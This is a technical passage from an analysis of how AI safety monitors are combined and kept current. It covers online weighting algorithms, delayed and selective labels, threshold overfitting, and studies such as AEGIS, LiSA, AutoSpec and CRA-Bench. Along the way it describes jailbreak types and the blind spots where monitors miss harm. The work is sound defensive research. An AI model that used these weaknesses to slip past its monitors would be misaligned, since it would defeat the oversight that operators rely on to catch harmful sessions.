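Plain Hedge counts old errors as much as recent ones. If one monitor has made 100 fewer errors than another and then starts to fail, it has to make 100 more errors than the other before their weights are equal, whatever the step size. Hedge's guarantee does not prevent this, because it only compares Hedge with the best single monitor over the whole period. A good aggregator for drifting traffic would have switched monitors partway through.

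A method called fixed share deals with this by redistributing a little weight after every update:

new share = (1 − σ) × share + σ/*K*

Wang and colleagues use the same step, with σ set to 0.001, in one of the methods they test. With three monitors, this keeps each share from falling below about 0.03%. At a step size of 0.5, a monitor at that minimum catches up with the leader after the leader makes at most about 16 more errors than it does. The drawback is that bad monitors always keep some influence.

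The algorithm can also discount old errors. With a half-life of 200 labels, for example, an error counts half as much after 200 more labels arrive. In the invented service, 200 labels is one day of reviews and includes about 15 harmful sessions, which is very little evidence for setting weights.

The step size η also matters for drift. *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) bounds regret by (ln *K*)/η + η*T*/2. The first term grows as η shrinks, because the algorithm takes longer to find the best monitor, and the second grows with η, because the algorithm overreacts to individual errors.

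An operator who doesn't know *T* in advance can use a step size of √(8 ln *K* / *t*) at session *t*, as *Online Learning with Many Experts* (2017) does. For three monitors, the step size falls from about 0.0094 after one day of full labels to 0.00094 after 100 days, so the aggregator responds more and more slowly. This is sensible when one monitor is always best, but not when the best monitor changes.

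AdaHedge instead sets the step size η from the monitors' past losses. It starts by following whichever monitor has the lowest loss so far. After each label, it compares the average loss under its current shares with a lower figure, −(1/η) ln(Σ share × e^(−η × loss)), and adds the difference to a running total. The step size is ln *K* divided by that total. It stays the same when all monitors have the same loss and shrinks only when they disagree. For example, if one of three equally weighted monitors is wrong, a step size of 0.5 falls to about 0.49. Because the step size never increases, AdaHedge cannot speed up again after drift.

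### Labels that arrive late

Reviewers may take days to label a session, and by then the aggregator has scored many more. The simplest solution is to store each monitor's output and apply the update when the label arrives. Another is to run several copies of the algorithm. Each copy handles one session and waits for its label before taking another, so it learns as if labels were immediate.

Copies preserve the guarantee but weaken it. If the algorithm needs *Q* copies, the bound that Wang and colleagues prove is

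√(*QT* ln *K*) + *Q*(4/3 ln *K* + 2)

for losses between 0 and 1. Suppose the invented service labels 200 sessions a day and each label takes a day, so that it needs about 201 copies. Over a year of 73,000 reviews, the bound for three monitors is about 4,700 errors, compared with 290 for immediate labels. Each copy would learn from only about one label a day.

Wang and colleagues tested both methods on consumer complaints to a US financial regulator. The task was to flag a complaint for review if the company would eventually pay the customer. The researchers used the companies' answers as labels and assumed that these took 15 or 60 days to arrive. A language model estimated the probability of payment for each of 203,357 complaints from 2019 to 2024. A miss counted as much as nine false alarms, so an operator who trusted the probabilities would flag every complaint above 10%.

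| Method | False alarms | Misses | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed 10% threshold | 35,288 | 1,600 | 0.244 |
| Costs corrected from recent errors | 18,850 | 2,594 | 0.207 |
| Two prediction-set rules | 15,796 | 2,805 | 0.202 |

Both adaptive methods use AdaHedge to choose between several flagging rules. The method that corrects costs uses copies of AdaHedge, while the method with prediction sets (sets of plausible outcomes) applies each label as it arrives. When every label arrived 60 days late, the second method's average loss was 0.201 instead of 0.202, so the longer delay did no harm at this cost ratio.

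The adaptive methods saved reviewers' time but missed more cases. The prediction-set method removed about 16 false alarms for each extra miss, which is worthwhile if a miss is as bad as nine false alarms but not if it is as bad as 100. Wang and colleagues repeated the test with a miss penalized as heavily as 19 false alarms. The method adjusted to the new penalty and did even better relative to the fixed rule, with an average loss of 0.308 against 0.535.

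Most of this gain appears to come from correcting the language model's probabilities. The model kept predicting payment in 6% to 8% of complaints, while the true share fell from 4.5% to 1.9%. Nobody tested a plain monthly recalibration, which might have achieved much of the same gain. AdaHedge added nothing here, since the two prediction-set rules had losses of 0.201 and 0.203 on their own. It was more useful as protection against choosing the worse rule. On air-quality data, where a miss counted as much as three false alarms, one rule had a loss of 1.83 and the other 2.21, and the combination had 1.83. In all twelve settings, the combination's loss was within 2.1% of the better rule's.

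Wang and colleagues also used every complaint as feedback, whether or not a method had flagged it. A monitor that gets labels only for flagged sessions would have no labels for most of its misses.

When a label arrives late, some operators use a faster substitute. *When Offline Evaluation Misleads* (2026), a study of push notifications, describes an outcome that arrives too late for online learning, so the algorithm has to optimise something measurable sooner. The study recommends first checking which substitute to use and whether an adaptive algorithm beats the best fixed message by enough to be worth using. In AI monitoring, the obvious substitute for a human reviewer's verdict is a language model's.

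### AEGIS

In NVIDIA's *AEGIS*, published in April 2024, Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues proposed using Hedge for AI safety. They trained three language models to recognise unsafe text and used Hedge to choose among them. Two were versions of Meta's Llama Guard. The defensive version counted text in a "Needs Caution" category as unsafe, and the permissive version counted it as safe. The third was a defensive version of NVIDIA's own 43-billion-parameter model.

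AEGIS follows Hedge's steps closely. All three models judge each prompt, the algorithm picks one model at random according to the weights, and the weights change after feedback. AEGIS does not blend the models' scores. There was reason to expect choosing to help, because the best model depended on the data. The table gives F1 scores.

| Safety model | OpenAI's moderation data | ToxicChat | NVIDIA's test set |
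|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard, defensive | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.85 |
| Llama Guard, permissive | 0.77 | 0.68 | 0.76 |
| NVIDIA model, defensive | 0.71 | 0.66 | 0.89 |

These differences partly reflect different definitions of unsafe content. An operator could find the right model for a new policy by testing all three once on a few hundred labelled cases.

In the online experiment, Ghosh and colleagues fed the algorithm prompts from OpenAI's moderation data one at a time. GPT-4 provided the feedback, and the algorithm never received the human labels. The curves show the algorithm approaching the performance of the best single model. Ghosh and colleagues report no detection or false alarm rates for the combined system and do not compare it with a fixed blend or a model chosen once and frozen.

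GPT-4 was also a questionable source of feedback. On a separate set of 100 test prompts about severe harms, it was right 89% of the time, while the three safety models scored between 97% and 100%. An algorithm that learns from GPT-4's judgments finds the model that matches them most often, which may not be the most accurate one.

The plain version of AEGIS used a step size of 0.05. If the leading model started to do badly, the algorithm might stay with it and adapt to the new best one "very slowly". This follows from the mathematics, because a model with a long good record has to lose its whole lead before another model can overtake it.

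Ghosh and colleagues therefore tried a second version that perturbs the weights, and found it did better when the best model changed. They describe the perturbation as random, but their printed formula adds the same amount, about 0.98, to every weight after each update. As printed, the formula works rather like fixed share. Old errors fade, and each model's long-run weight is roughly proportional to one over its error rate. A model that is wrong 20% of the time would get about 60% of the weight against a model that is wrong 30% of the time, so the algorithm would never settle on the better one. Ghosh and colleagues also suggest that the perturbation makes the system harder to attack, but left testing this to future work.

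In deployment, AEGIS would alternate between short phases of adaptation and much longer phases in which the chosen model works alone while staff watch its performance, because constantly running every model and labelling every prompt would cost too much. Most of the time it would be a single frozen model that the operator re-selects now and then, which is much closer to scheduled refitting than to continuous learning.

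### Revising rules instead of weights

More recent systems that learn from deployment tend to change written policies or rules. Google's *LiSA* (Kim, Miculicich and colleagues, 2026) leaves its safety model unchanged and gives it a memory of written policies. A language model turns each user's report of a mistake into a general policy, such as one that allows professionals in confidential roles to share public information. Where similar cases have received opposite labels, LiSA adds narrower rules for each label.

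LiSA uses a general policy only after enough cases have supported it. If a policy has been right *s* times and wrong *c* times, LiSA estimates its accuracy cautiously, using a low percentile of a Beta(1 + *s*, 1 + *c*) distribution. At the 10th percentile, a policy with one success and no failures scores 0.32 and one with ten successes and no failures scores 0.81, although both have a simple accuracy of 1.

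Across three benchmarks on privacy and harmful agent behaviour, LiSA raised the average F1 score of a small Gemini model from 0.818 to 0.962. When Kim and colleagues flipped 20% of the reported labels, the score was 0.917 with LiSA's cautious estimate and 0.854 without it. An online aggregator could use similar caution by limiting how far a weight can move until enough labels support the change. However, the deployment was simulated, and at the end of each day the system received reports of its mistakes, including harmful actions it had allowed, which may go unnoticed in real use.

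*AUTOSPEC* (Ma, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) edits safety rules that a person can read. It starts with expert-written rules and a set of agent sessions that people have labelled safe or unsafe. The program finds the sessions that the rules get wrong and searches for conditions that separate the false alarms from the misses. It then proposes an edit and keeps it only if the rules' overall score improves. For example, a rule against destructive file operations might gain an exception for temporary files.

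In tests on agents that run code, AutoSpec cut false alarms from 31 to two and misses from one to zero, which raised F1 from 0.698 to 0.980. For simulated household robots, F1 rose from 0.493 to 0.933. Ma and colleagues say they tested the rules on sessions that weren't used to edit them. But the robot results cover 52 unsafe sessions, the same number as in the whole dataset, so that score seems to include sessions that were used to edit the rules.

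The code test had at most 100 safe sessions, so two false alarms mean a rate of at least 2%. At that rate, the hypothetical service would produce about 2,000 false alarms a day, ten times what reviewers can read. An operator could still use such rules as one signal in a blend. Ma and colleagues intend AutoSpec for periodic maintenance, and the readable rules let staff check each edit before it takes effect.

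*GuardrailAgent* (2026) learns from jailbreaks that its check on the user's prompt misses but its check on the model's answer catches. It saves these prompts as candidates for its library of known attacks. This gives it feedback without a human reviewer, but it learns nothing from attacks that get past both checks.

No laboratory appears to have reported running a production monitor that updates its blend weights as labels arrive. Anthropic's published blend is fixed. NVIDIA released one of the AEGIS models separately as *Aegis AI Content Safety LlamaGuard Defensive 1.0*, and its later *nemotron 3 content safety* is also a single fine-tuned model. Some companies may update weights online privately, since they do not publish everything about their safeguards.

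The closest published example from production is *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026), which describes a deployed safety classifier with 1.7 billion parameters. When the operators' system confirms a trigger for an update, a group of AI agents prepares a new version. Versions that fail validation go back for repair, and one that passes replaces the old classifier. The classifier has been through six such rounds and stays frozen between them.

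## Overfitting when harmful cases are rare

An aggregator overfits when its weights reflect coincidences in the labelled cases it learned from. Suppose eight of an operator's ten harmful examples happened at night. A signal for the time of day would then get a high weight, even if attackers are just as active by day, and the aggregator would do worse on new sessions than on old ones. This can happen whether engineers fit the weights once or the weights change with every label. Monitors are especially prone to overfitting because they have few harmful cases to learn from.

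### Counting harmful cases

When harmful sessions are rare, their number limits how precisely an aggregator's weights can be fitted. Wang (2020) proved this for logistic regression in *Logistic Regression for Massive Data with Rare Events*. When harmful cases are a tiny share of the data, the errors in the fitted weights shrink in proportion to 1/√*n*, where *n* is the number of harmful cases, and the number of benign cases does not appear in the formula. For independent signals with a standard deviation of 1 among harmful sessions, each weight has a standard error of about 1/√*n*. If a service has 100,000 sessions a day and 20 are harmful, one day's data gives a standard error of about 0.22, and a million extra benign sessions would barely reduce it.

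An operator can therefore drop most of the benign sessions with little loss of accuracy, provided the remaining ones still far outnumber the harmful ones. The operator then needs to correct the fitted constant by adding the logarithm of the share of benign sessions kept. Copying harmful sessions to balance the data adds no information, and Wang shows it can make the weights less accurate.

Errors in the weights turn the blend away from its best direction. With *k* independent signals and a best possible separation of *D*, the fitted weights keep roughly this share of the separation:

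1 / √(1 + (*k* − 1) / (*nD*²))

The formula has *k* − 1 instead of *k* because an error that scales all the weights by the same factor does not affect the ranking. The table applies the formula to the invented service, with a best separation of 2.5. The best weights would catch 6.9 harmful sessions a day.

| Independent harmful cases used for fitting | Caught daily, two signals | Caught daily, ten signals |
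|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6.6 | 4.8 |
| 20 | 6.8 | 6.3 |
| 100 | 6.9 | 6.7 |

For two signals with gaps of 2 and 1.5, fitted weights need only about eight harmful cases to match equal weights. With ten signals, they would need about 70, assuming the equal blend was just as close to the best one. Fitting a couple of weights is therefore fairly safe even with little data.

But the harmful cases have to be independent. If one attacker runs the same script in 20 sessions, the operator has learned about one script. The formula that reduced nine language-model judges to about two independent votes works here too. If the signals' deviations from their averages have a correlation of 0.5 between any two of the 20 sessions, the sessions are worth

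20 / (1 + 19 × 0.5) ≈ 1.9

independent cases.

### Measuring small improvements

Testing has the same problem. Suppose an operator has 38 harmful test cases and an aggregator that truly detects 80% of such cases. The standard error of the measured detection rate is

√(0.8 × 0.2 / 38) ≈ 0.065

or 6.5 percentage points, so the test could easily give anything from 67% to 93%. In the two-signal example, the best weights improve detection over equal weights by about one point. To get the standard error down to one point, the operator would need 1,600 harmful cases, which is every harmful session in the invented service for 80 days.

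Testing two sets of weights on the same cases helps, because only the cases on which they disagree affect the comparison. Suppose that, out of 38 harmful cases, the new weights catch three that the old ones missed and lose none. Measured detection rises by eight percentage points, but if the two sets were equally good and disagreed on three cases, a result this one-sided in either direction would occur a quarter of the time. With six such cases, a gain of 16 points, that chance would fall below 5%.

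Trying many sets of weights and keeping the best one exaggerates how well it performs. If 20 aggregators each have a true detection rate of 80% and make independent errors, the best of them will catch about 91% of the 38 test cases on average. Real blends share signals and make similar errors, so the exaggeration is usually smaller. This was probably true of the blend weight that Anthropic chose on its test set.

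### Shortcuts in CRA-Bench

Having many harmful examples does not help much if they are all alike. CRA-Bench, the collection of artificial conversations in *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems*, has as many harmful conversations as benign ones, but they cover only three kinds of attack, or five in the extended version. The researchers held out each kind of attack in turn, trained their sequence model on the others, and tested it on the one held out. The table shows the average AUROC on the unseen attacks. The last column averages only the three attacks that appear in both experiments.

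| Training method | Trained on two kinds | Trained on four kinds | Trained on four kinds, same three attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.384 | 0.628 | 0.586 |
| Adversarial | 0.259 | 0.647 | 0.590 |
| Covariance alignment | 0.385 | 0.635 | 0.576 |

Every version trained on two kinds of attack did worse than guessing. Versions trained on four kinds did much better, though some of the improvement comes from adding two easier attacks to the average. They also had twice as many conversations to learn from.

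Even the adversarially trained model with the best average score, 0.647, failed badly on one type of attack. It scored 1.000 on attacks that gradually wear down a model's refusals, but only 0.259 on attacks that split a forbidden request into harmless-looking pieces. Refusals probably transferred well because they look similar across topics.

Much of what the sequence model learned was specific to the benchmark. The first version of CRA-Bench used 75 fixed templates, and one user message appeared 200 times, so the model could memorise wording. It also learned misleading links between signals and harm. When trained without attacks that gather private details about a person, it had an AUROC of 0.000 on them, ranking every harmful conversation below every benign one. The benign conversations about famous people caused this error, as they had with the hand-set blend.

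Conversation length can be a shortcut too. In CoSafe, another collection the researchers examined, every gradually escalating attack has three user messages and every comparison conversation has one, so counting messages gives a perfect AUROC. The hand-set blend scored 0.9999 there, but 0.083 when the researchers compared the same attacks with ordinary chats that also had three messages.

The researchers tried two ways to prevent shortcuts. One, adversarial training, adds a small network that learns to predict the kind of attack from the sequence model's internal state. Training then adjusts the sequence model to make that prediction fail while still predicting harm. This should remove features specific to one kind of attack, but training on only two kinds gives it too little variety to work with. The strength of the adjustment also matters. With four kinds of attack in training, a strength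 of 0.3 gave an average AUROC of 0.465, and 0.1 gave 0.647. The researchers seem to have chosen 0.1 using results on the held-out attacks, so 0.647 is probably too high.

Covariance alignment penalises a model when its internal features vary together differently for different kinds of attack. It did better than adversarial training on unseen attacks that get the assistant to play an unrestricted character (0.984 against 0.705), but worse on attacks that hide a harmful request among long harmless messages (0.461 against 0.762). On the three attacks common to both experiments, neither method made much difference once the model had four kinds to learn from. Training on a greater variety of attacks helped far more than either.

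Results on human-written conversations were more encouraging. The plain model, trained only on artificial conversations, reached an AUROC of 0.919 on 750 attacks and 222 ordinary chats, and the adversarial model reached 0.929. The attacks and chats came from different collections, so differences in style may have made them easier to tell apart. But at the threshold set on artificial conversations, the plain model caught only 21% of the attacks, with a false alarm rate of 1.8%.

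### Thresholds also overfit

The threshold also has to be fitted, and it depends mainly on the few benign cases with the highest scores. In Gao's test with planted instructions, an agent attempted each task ten times. The threshold for a 5% false alarm rate was the second-highest score among 100 benign cases, and the threshold for a 10% rate was the fifth-highest.

Despite its AUROC of 0.92, the monitor caught none of the 38 harmful cases at the 5% threshold and only four at the 10% threshold. It raised no false alarms on 75 benign cases at either threshold. Catching none of 38 is compatible with a true detection rate of up to about 9%, which would still be poor. The gap between the AUROC and the detection rate is partly due to the AUROC counting each attempt separately, while the alarm rates count whole cases.

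In the same test, two activation-based monitors had false alarm rates of 18.7% and 20.0%, above the intended maximum of 10%. A monitor that used only visible information also had a rate of 20.0%, which suggests that the test cases differed from the cases Gao used to set the thresholds. More calibration cases like the original ones would not have solved this.

*Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* reports an even more fragile threshold. The adversarially trained model flagged all 1,000 ordinary chats at a threshold of 0.476 and none at 0.492. The reported detection rate rose from 90% to 100% at the higher threshold, which is impossible if both figures come from the same model and conversations.

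A threshold that just meets a false-alarm limit on past cases will often exceed it on new ones, even when the new cases resemble the old. In *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*, Tong, Feng and Li (2016) simulated 1,000 datasets of 1,000 cases each. For each dataset, they picked the lowest threshold that kept the observed false-alarm rate at or below 5%. The true rate was above 5% in about half of the datasets, because chance makes the observed rate too low about as often as too high.

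The operator needs a margin of safety, and the most cautious choice is to set the threshold at the highest score among *n* benign cases. If the limit on the false alarm rate is α, this threshold is too low only when none of the *n* cases comes from the highest-scoring share α of benign sessions. Each case falls outside that share with probability 1 − α, so if the cases are independent, all of them do with probability (1 − α)ⁿ. Keeping this probability at or below 5% leads to Gao's formula for the minimum sample, which gave about 1,620 benign sessions for the invented service's limit of 0.185%. A false alarm limit of 5% needs only 59 cases, since 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 0.05, and a limit of 10% needs 29.

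With so few cases, the threshold will usually be stricter than necessary. Setting it at the highest of 59 benign scores gives an average false alarm rate of 1/60, or 1.7%, so the monitor misses harm that it could have caught within the 5% limit. With more benign cases, the threshold can be set closer to the limit. Gao could use the twelfth-highest score in a test with 372 benign cases, for an expected rate of 3.2%. One day's traffic in the invented service would allow a threshold at roughly the 160th-highest benign score, for a rate of about 0.16%.

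The benign cases used to set a threshold have to be independent, so multiple scores from the same task don't count as separate cases. In a web-browsing benchmark, Gao's test data included 2,237 scored steps from 173 sessions. But the data for setting the threshold had only 23 independent benign tasks, too few even for a 10% limit, so Gao set no threshold.

A busy service can easily collect enough benign sessions to measure a monitor's false positive rate, but measuring its detection rate with equal confidence is much harder. To be 95% confident that the monitor catches at least 95% of a certain kind of attack, an operator needs 59 independent examples of that attack, and the monitor has to catch all of them.

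### What continual updating adds

An online aggregator that discounts old labels learns its weights from little effective data, however many years it runs. With a half-life of 15 harmful cases, the weights rest on the equivalent of about 43 equally weighted harmful cases. In the example with ten signals, the aggregator would catch about 6.6 harmful sessions a day instead of 6.9, even if the best weights never changed. If the harmful cases came in groups of five near-identical sessions, the equivalent number would fall to about nine. The aggregator would then overfit to the details of the latest few attacks, and its daily catch would fall to about 5.6.

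*Model Averaging and its Use in Economics* (2017) reports that Stock and Watson found a similar pattern in economics, where the best schemes for weighting forecasts often adapted little or not at all to the data. Updating after every case did best in Dasari's simulations, but a monitor gets far less evidence about harm than the models in those simulations did.

Repeated testing on the same cases can also cause overfitting. Suppose engineers check every proposed update on the same 38 harmful validation cases and accept it if it catches more of them. After enough rounds, they will have accepted many changes that helped only by luck. The weights now fit the validation cases too, even though the algorithm never trained on them directly. An operator can slow this down by adding new cases and keeping a separate test set that nobody uses to choose weights, but the test set leaves fewer harmful cases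 for training and validation.

Each update also changes the scores, so the old threshold may no longer be right. Gao points out that the guarantee for one threshold does not cover a series of redeployments. If each weekly update has an independent 5% chance of exceeding the false alarm limit, there is a 93% chance that at least one of 52 updates will exceed it. Dividing the 5% among all 52 updates raises the minimum sample for each update from about 1,620 benign sessions to about 3,750, which is still a small part of one day's traffic.

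### Remedies and their costs

The most direct remedy is shrinkage, which pulls the fitted weights towards equal ones. For *K* signals,

new weight = (1 − λ) × fitted weight + λ/*K*

where the fitted weights add up to 1. If they are 0.8 and 0.2, a λ of 0.5 changes them to 0.65 and 0.35. *When and Why Naïve Diversification Works* (2026) describes a version for forecasts that chooses λ from the data.

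For two signals, the most accurate weights on average come from

λ = *v* / (*v* + *b*²)

where *v* is the variance of the error in the fitted weight and *b* is the distance between the best weight and one half. With gaps of 2 and 1.5, λ should be about 0.62 after five harmful cases, 0.29 after 20 and 0.08 after 100. The operator does not know the best weight, however, so choosing λ takes either judgement or yet another estimate.

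Penalties on large weights can have the same effect. *Flexible global forecast combinations* (2022) shows that if the weights must add up to 1, a strong enough penalty on their squares makes them equal. In 1,000 simulated datasets, *L2-Relaxation* (2020) found, as expected, that weights close to the fitted ones had little bias but varied a lot, while weights close to equal had more bias and varied less. Clemen and Winkler proposed a Bayesian version in 1986, which *A Bayesian Framework for Combining Valuation Estimates* (2007) describes as averaging fitted weights with prior ones.

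Shrinking weights toward equality does harm when some signals are useless. On the later version of CRA-Bench, the best weights for the three signals were 0, 0.05 and 0.95. Moving them halfway to equality would give 0.17, 0.19 and 0.64, raising the two poor signals' share of the total weight from 5% to 36%. An operator should remove bad signals before shrinking the weights of the rest.

Sign constraints help most when signals are correlated. For example, with gaps of 2 and 1.5 and a correlation of 0.8, the second signal's best weight is slightly negative, but a fit to 20 harmful cases would give it the wrong sign about 23% of the time. Requiring positive weights avoids this instability and loses very little separation.

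Zou, Vasnev and colleagues (2025) explain in *A theoretical comparison of weight constraints in forecast combination and model averaging* that requiring weights to be non-negative and add up to 1 is a form of shrinkage, with the same effect as reducing some of the estimated variances and covariances. The constrained weights fit the training data less well and may be biased, but they vary less between training samples. They can also be exactly zero, which is dangerous if the ignored signal detects a rare kind of harm. A small minimum weight would prevent that, and SpamAssassin's developers also limited the maximum.

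A sign constraint can improve a monitor even while lowering its benchmark score. It would stop an aggregator from learning that revealing more personal information means less risk, a pattern that held for one kind of attack in CRA-Bench. The aggregator would score lower on those conversations, but the pattern probably would not hold for real private data.

An aggregator with fewer fitted parameters is also less likely to fit chance patterns in its training data. *Geometry-Lite* (Sim and Park, 2026) compared safety probes on nine language models and seven benchmarks. Some probes fitted a boundary between safe and unsafe prompts at each layer of the model, while simpler ones used the difference between the average safe and average unsafe activations. On new prompts from the same benchmarks, the fitted probes had an AUROC of 0.954 and the simpler ones 0.911. But when Sim and Park left the hardest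 benchmarks out of training, the simpler probes separated safe and unsafe prompts in those benchmarks more reliably. A simple aggregator may therefore do better on unfamiliar attacks even if it does worse in an ordinary test.

How an operator splits the data determines which kinds of overfitting a test can reveal. Putting all of a user's sessions in either the training data or the test data prevents near-copies from appearing in both. In one of Gao's tests, 207 of 969 requests also appeared in the training data, but removing them lowered detection at the 5% threshold only from 72% to 71%. Holding out whole kinds of attack had a much larger effect on CRA-Bench. The plain sequence model's AUROC was at least 0.86 on each of the five kinds when it had trained on all of them, but averaged 0.628 on kinds it had not seen.

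Holding out one kind of attack leaves fewer harmful cases for training, and the average result over five kinds only roughly predicts how well a method will do on a new kind. The operator can use these tests to choose a method, then fit the final weights on every kind of attack so that no training data is lost.

An online aggregator can also use a smaller step size or a longer memory. A half-life of 150 harmful cases instead of 15 would raise the equivalent number of cases from 43 to about 430 and remove most of the noise. But even with 15 confirmed harmful sessions a day, evidence from before a probe broke would still have half its original weight ten days later, so an operator who chooses slow updates needs a separate way to spot broken signals.

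## How a monitor's own alarms distort its feedback

A longer memory gives an online aggregator more labels to learn from, but nearly all of them come from sessions the monitor selected. Researchers call these selective labels because an earlier decision determines which cases get labeled. They cast doubt on the third premise of the argument for online weights, that feedback shows when the best weights have changed.

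### A signal that nobody checks

Suppose the invented service has two signals, A and B, that count as 1 when they fire and 0 otherwise. Their weights are 0.7 and 0.3, and the alarm threshold is 0.5. A fires on 200 sessions a day, including 15 of the 20 harmful ones. B fires on 500 other sessions, including the remaining five harmful ones. Reviewers receive the sessions where A fires, which score 0.7, but not those where B fires, which score 0.3.

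By chance, B also fires on about one of A's 200 sessions each day. A reviewer reads that session, but it is no more likely to be harmful than the other 199. An aggregator fitted to these labels would therefore give B a weight close to zero. Hedge, which lowers a monitor's weight after each error, would penalize B as heavily, because it would count 15 missed harmful sessions against B every day but never count the five that A misses.

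The problem would not show in the operator's records. Every confirmed harmful session set off A, so A appears to catch every harmful session, although its true detection rate is 75%. If attackers changed their methods so that ten of the 15 harmful sessions that A catches each day set off only B instead, the confirmed count would fall to five, and the operator might conclude that the service had become safer.

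### Reviewing sessions that raised no alarm

To break the loop, reviewers have to read some sessions that raised no alarm. Suppose the operator spends 50 of the 200 daily reviews on random unflagged sessions. There are 99,800 of these and five are harmful, so the reviewers find on average

5 × 50 / 99,800 ≈ 0.0025

harmful sessions a day, or one every 400 days. If they instead read 50 of the 500 sessions where only B fired, they find one every two days. With two signals, fitted weights needed about eight harmful cases to match equal weights. Targeted reviews would find eight of B's cases in about 16 days, and random reviews would take almost nine years.

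Random reviews are still the only way to find harm that no signal shows, but they reveal only large failures. Fifty reviews a day would find one case a week only if the monitor were missing about 285 harmful sessions every day.

Exploration also reduces the number of harmful sessions caught. Each of A's sessions has a 7.5% chance of being harmful, and each of B's has a 1% chance. If the operator moves 50 randomly chosen reviews from A to B, reviewers catch on average 3.75 fewer harmful sessions a day from A and 0.5 more from B. Even an operator who knew these rates would catch the most harm by using all 200 reviews on A. Exploration does show the operator that B's kind of harm exists, which is a reason to hire reviewers, improve B or have a language model screen B's 500 sessions.

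Learning this need not take long. Fifty targeted reviews a day for ten days would give a better than 99% chance of finding at least one case. After that, ten reviews a day would find a case about every ten days.

### Correcting for uneven sampling

Suppose reviewers now read a random 150 of A's 200 sessions and a random 50 of B's 500. They confirm about 11.25 harmful sessions a day from A and 0.5 from B. B then accounts for 4% of the confirmed harm, although its true share is 25%.

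Inverse-probability weighting corrects this by dividing each label by the chance that its session would get a review. That chance is 0.75 for A's sessions and 0.1 for B's, so the weighted totals are

11.25 / 0.75 = 15 and 0.5 / 0.1 = 5

which are the true numbers. The method works because a session with a review probability of *q* counts as 1/*q* with probability *q* and as nothing otherwise, which averages out to 1. It cannot help when *q* is zero. In this example, the 99,300 sessions where neither signal fired have no chance of a review, so no weighting can recover any harm among them.

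Weighting adds variance. For each harmful session, the weighted count has a variance of (1 − *q*)/*q*, which is 0.33 at a review probability of 0.75 and 9 at 0.1. The daily estimate for B's five sessions has a standard deviation of about 6.7. On most days the estimate is zero, and on the others it is usually 10 or 20. Averaged over 100 days, the standard deviation falls to 0.67, which is low enough to show that B matters. With 50 random reviews a day, each harmful session found would count as about 2,000. Even averaged over a year, the estimate would have a standard deviation of about 5.2, more than the true value of five.

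In an online aggregator, this variance directly affects the weights. Castro, Hellström and van Erven (2023), in *Adaptive Selective Sampling for Online Prediction with Experts*, use a version of Hedge that multiplies a monitor's weight by exp(−η × loss / *q*) after each label, where η is the step size and *q* is the session's review probability. With η at 0.5, an error with a loss of 1 cuts the monitor's weight to 61% of its previous value if review was certain, but to 0.7% if *q* was 0.1. A reviewer's mistake also counts ten times as much at that probability. The operator can use a much smaller step size or cap the factor 1/*q*, but a cap brings back some of the bias.

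### Apple tasting

The theory of one-sided feedback goes back to *Apple Tasting* (Helmbold, Littlestone and Long, 2000), in which a learner decides whether to taste or discard each apple in a series. Tasting a rotten apple and discarding a good one are both mistakes, but the learner finds out whether an apple was good only by tasting it. In monitoring, raising an alarm corresponds to tasting, and harmful sessions are the good apples because they are the ones worth a reviewer's time.

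Raman, Subedi and colleagues (2023), in a paper also titled *Apple Tasting*, describe the original result. Take an algorithm that learns from a label for every case and makes at most *M*₊ false alarms and *M*₋ misses. Helmbold and colleagues convert it into one that learns only from its own alarms and makes, on average, at most

*M*₊ + 2√(*TM*₋)

mistakes over *T* cases. The number of false alarms does not grow with *T*, because every false alarm reveals its own error. Misses reveal nothing, so the learner has to look for them.

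A rough calculation shows where the square root comes from. Suppose the learner checks, with probability *q*, each case it would otherwise ignore. It then makes up to *qT* unnecessary checks. Each kind of miss happens about 1/*q* times before a check reveals it, which adds about *M*₋/*q* misses. The total, *qT* + *M*₋/*q*, is smallest when *q* = √(*M*₋/*T*), where it equals 2√(*TM*₋).

If both limits are ten and there are 100,000 sessions, the learner should check 1% of the sessions it would otherwise ignore. The bound on its mistakes is 2,010, compared with 20 for an algorithm that sees every label. In the invented service, those checks alone would require about 1,000 reviews a day. The guarantee is also weak when harm is rare, as Hedge's was. A monitor that never raised an alarm would make 20 mistakes a day, and its total would take about 27 years to exceed the bound, which grows with the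 number of sessions.

An example from Raman and colleagues shows this asymmetry. Suppose sessions come in endlessly many types and only one type is harmful. A learner that gets every label makes one mistake, when the harmful type first appears. If it gets labels only for the sessions it flags, its number of mistakes grows with √*T*, because nothing indicates which type to check. If every type is harmful except one, the same learner can flag everything until its first false alarm reveals the exception. AI monitoring is much closer to the case with one harmful type.

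An operator with a day's sessions in storage can choose which to review next, which the original theory doesn't allow for. *Self-Directed Apple Tasting* (Devale, Phillips and Ramaswami, 2026) analyses this version. When some rule in the learner's set fits every label, choosing the order can reduce the number of mistakes to a constant or to roughly log *n* for some sets of rules, where *n* is the number of cases. But the problem with one harmful type still leads to roughly √*n* mistakes, because all the unchecked types look equally promising. When no rule fits perfectly, regret also grows roughly as √*n* at best.

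The usual remedy is to check a random sample of the cases that the learner would reject. *Active Imitation Learning with Noisy Guidance* (2020) uses one of Helmbold and colleagues' algorithms in this way to train a classifier that predicts when a simple rule will disagree with an expert. It ran separate random checks for each action the rule could recommend, and made them more frequent when some actions were much more common than others. A monitor could similarly reserve some reviews for each signal, so that a common signal doesn't use up all of them.

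Checks do not have to be random. In *Deterministic Apple Tasting*, Chase and Mehalel (2024) proved that whenever a set of rules is learnable in the perfect-fit case, a learner can learn it without randomness. But a fixed schedule has no review probabilities, so an operator who wants inverse-probability weighting still needs random checks.

### Choosing which labels to ask for

Label-efficient prediction is a related problem in which the learner can ask for the label of any case, but not too often. Cesa-Bianchi, Lugosi and Stoltz (2005), in *Minimizing regret with label efficient prediction*, found matching upper and lower bounds for it. According to Castro and colleagues, there are cases where a learner that sees *m* labels among *n* cases has a regret of at least a constant times

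*n*√(ln(*N* − 1) / *m*)

where *N* is the number of monitors. With 200 labels for 100,000 sessions, worst-case regret is about √500, or 22, times what it would be with a label for every session.

In the worst case, a learner can do no better than toss a coin to decide which labels to request. In easier cases, Castro and colleagues save labels by asking mainly when the monitors disagree. If monitors with a share *x* of the total weight vote "harmful", the learner can request the label with probability

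4*x*(1 − *x*) + η/3

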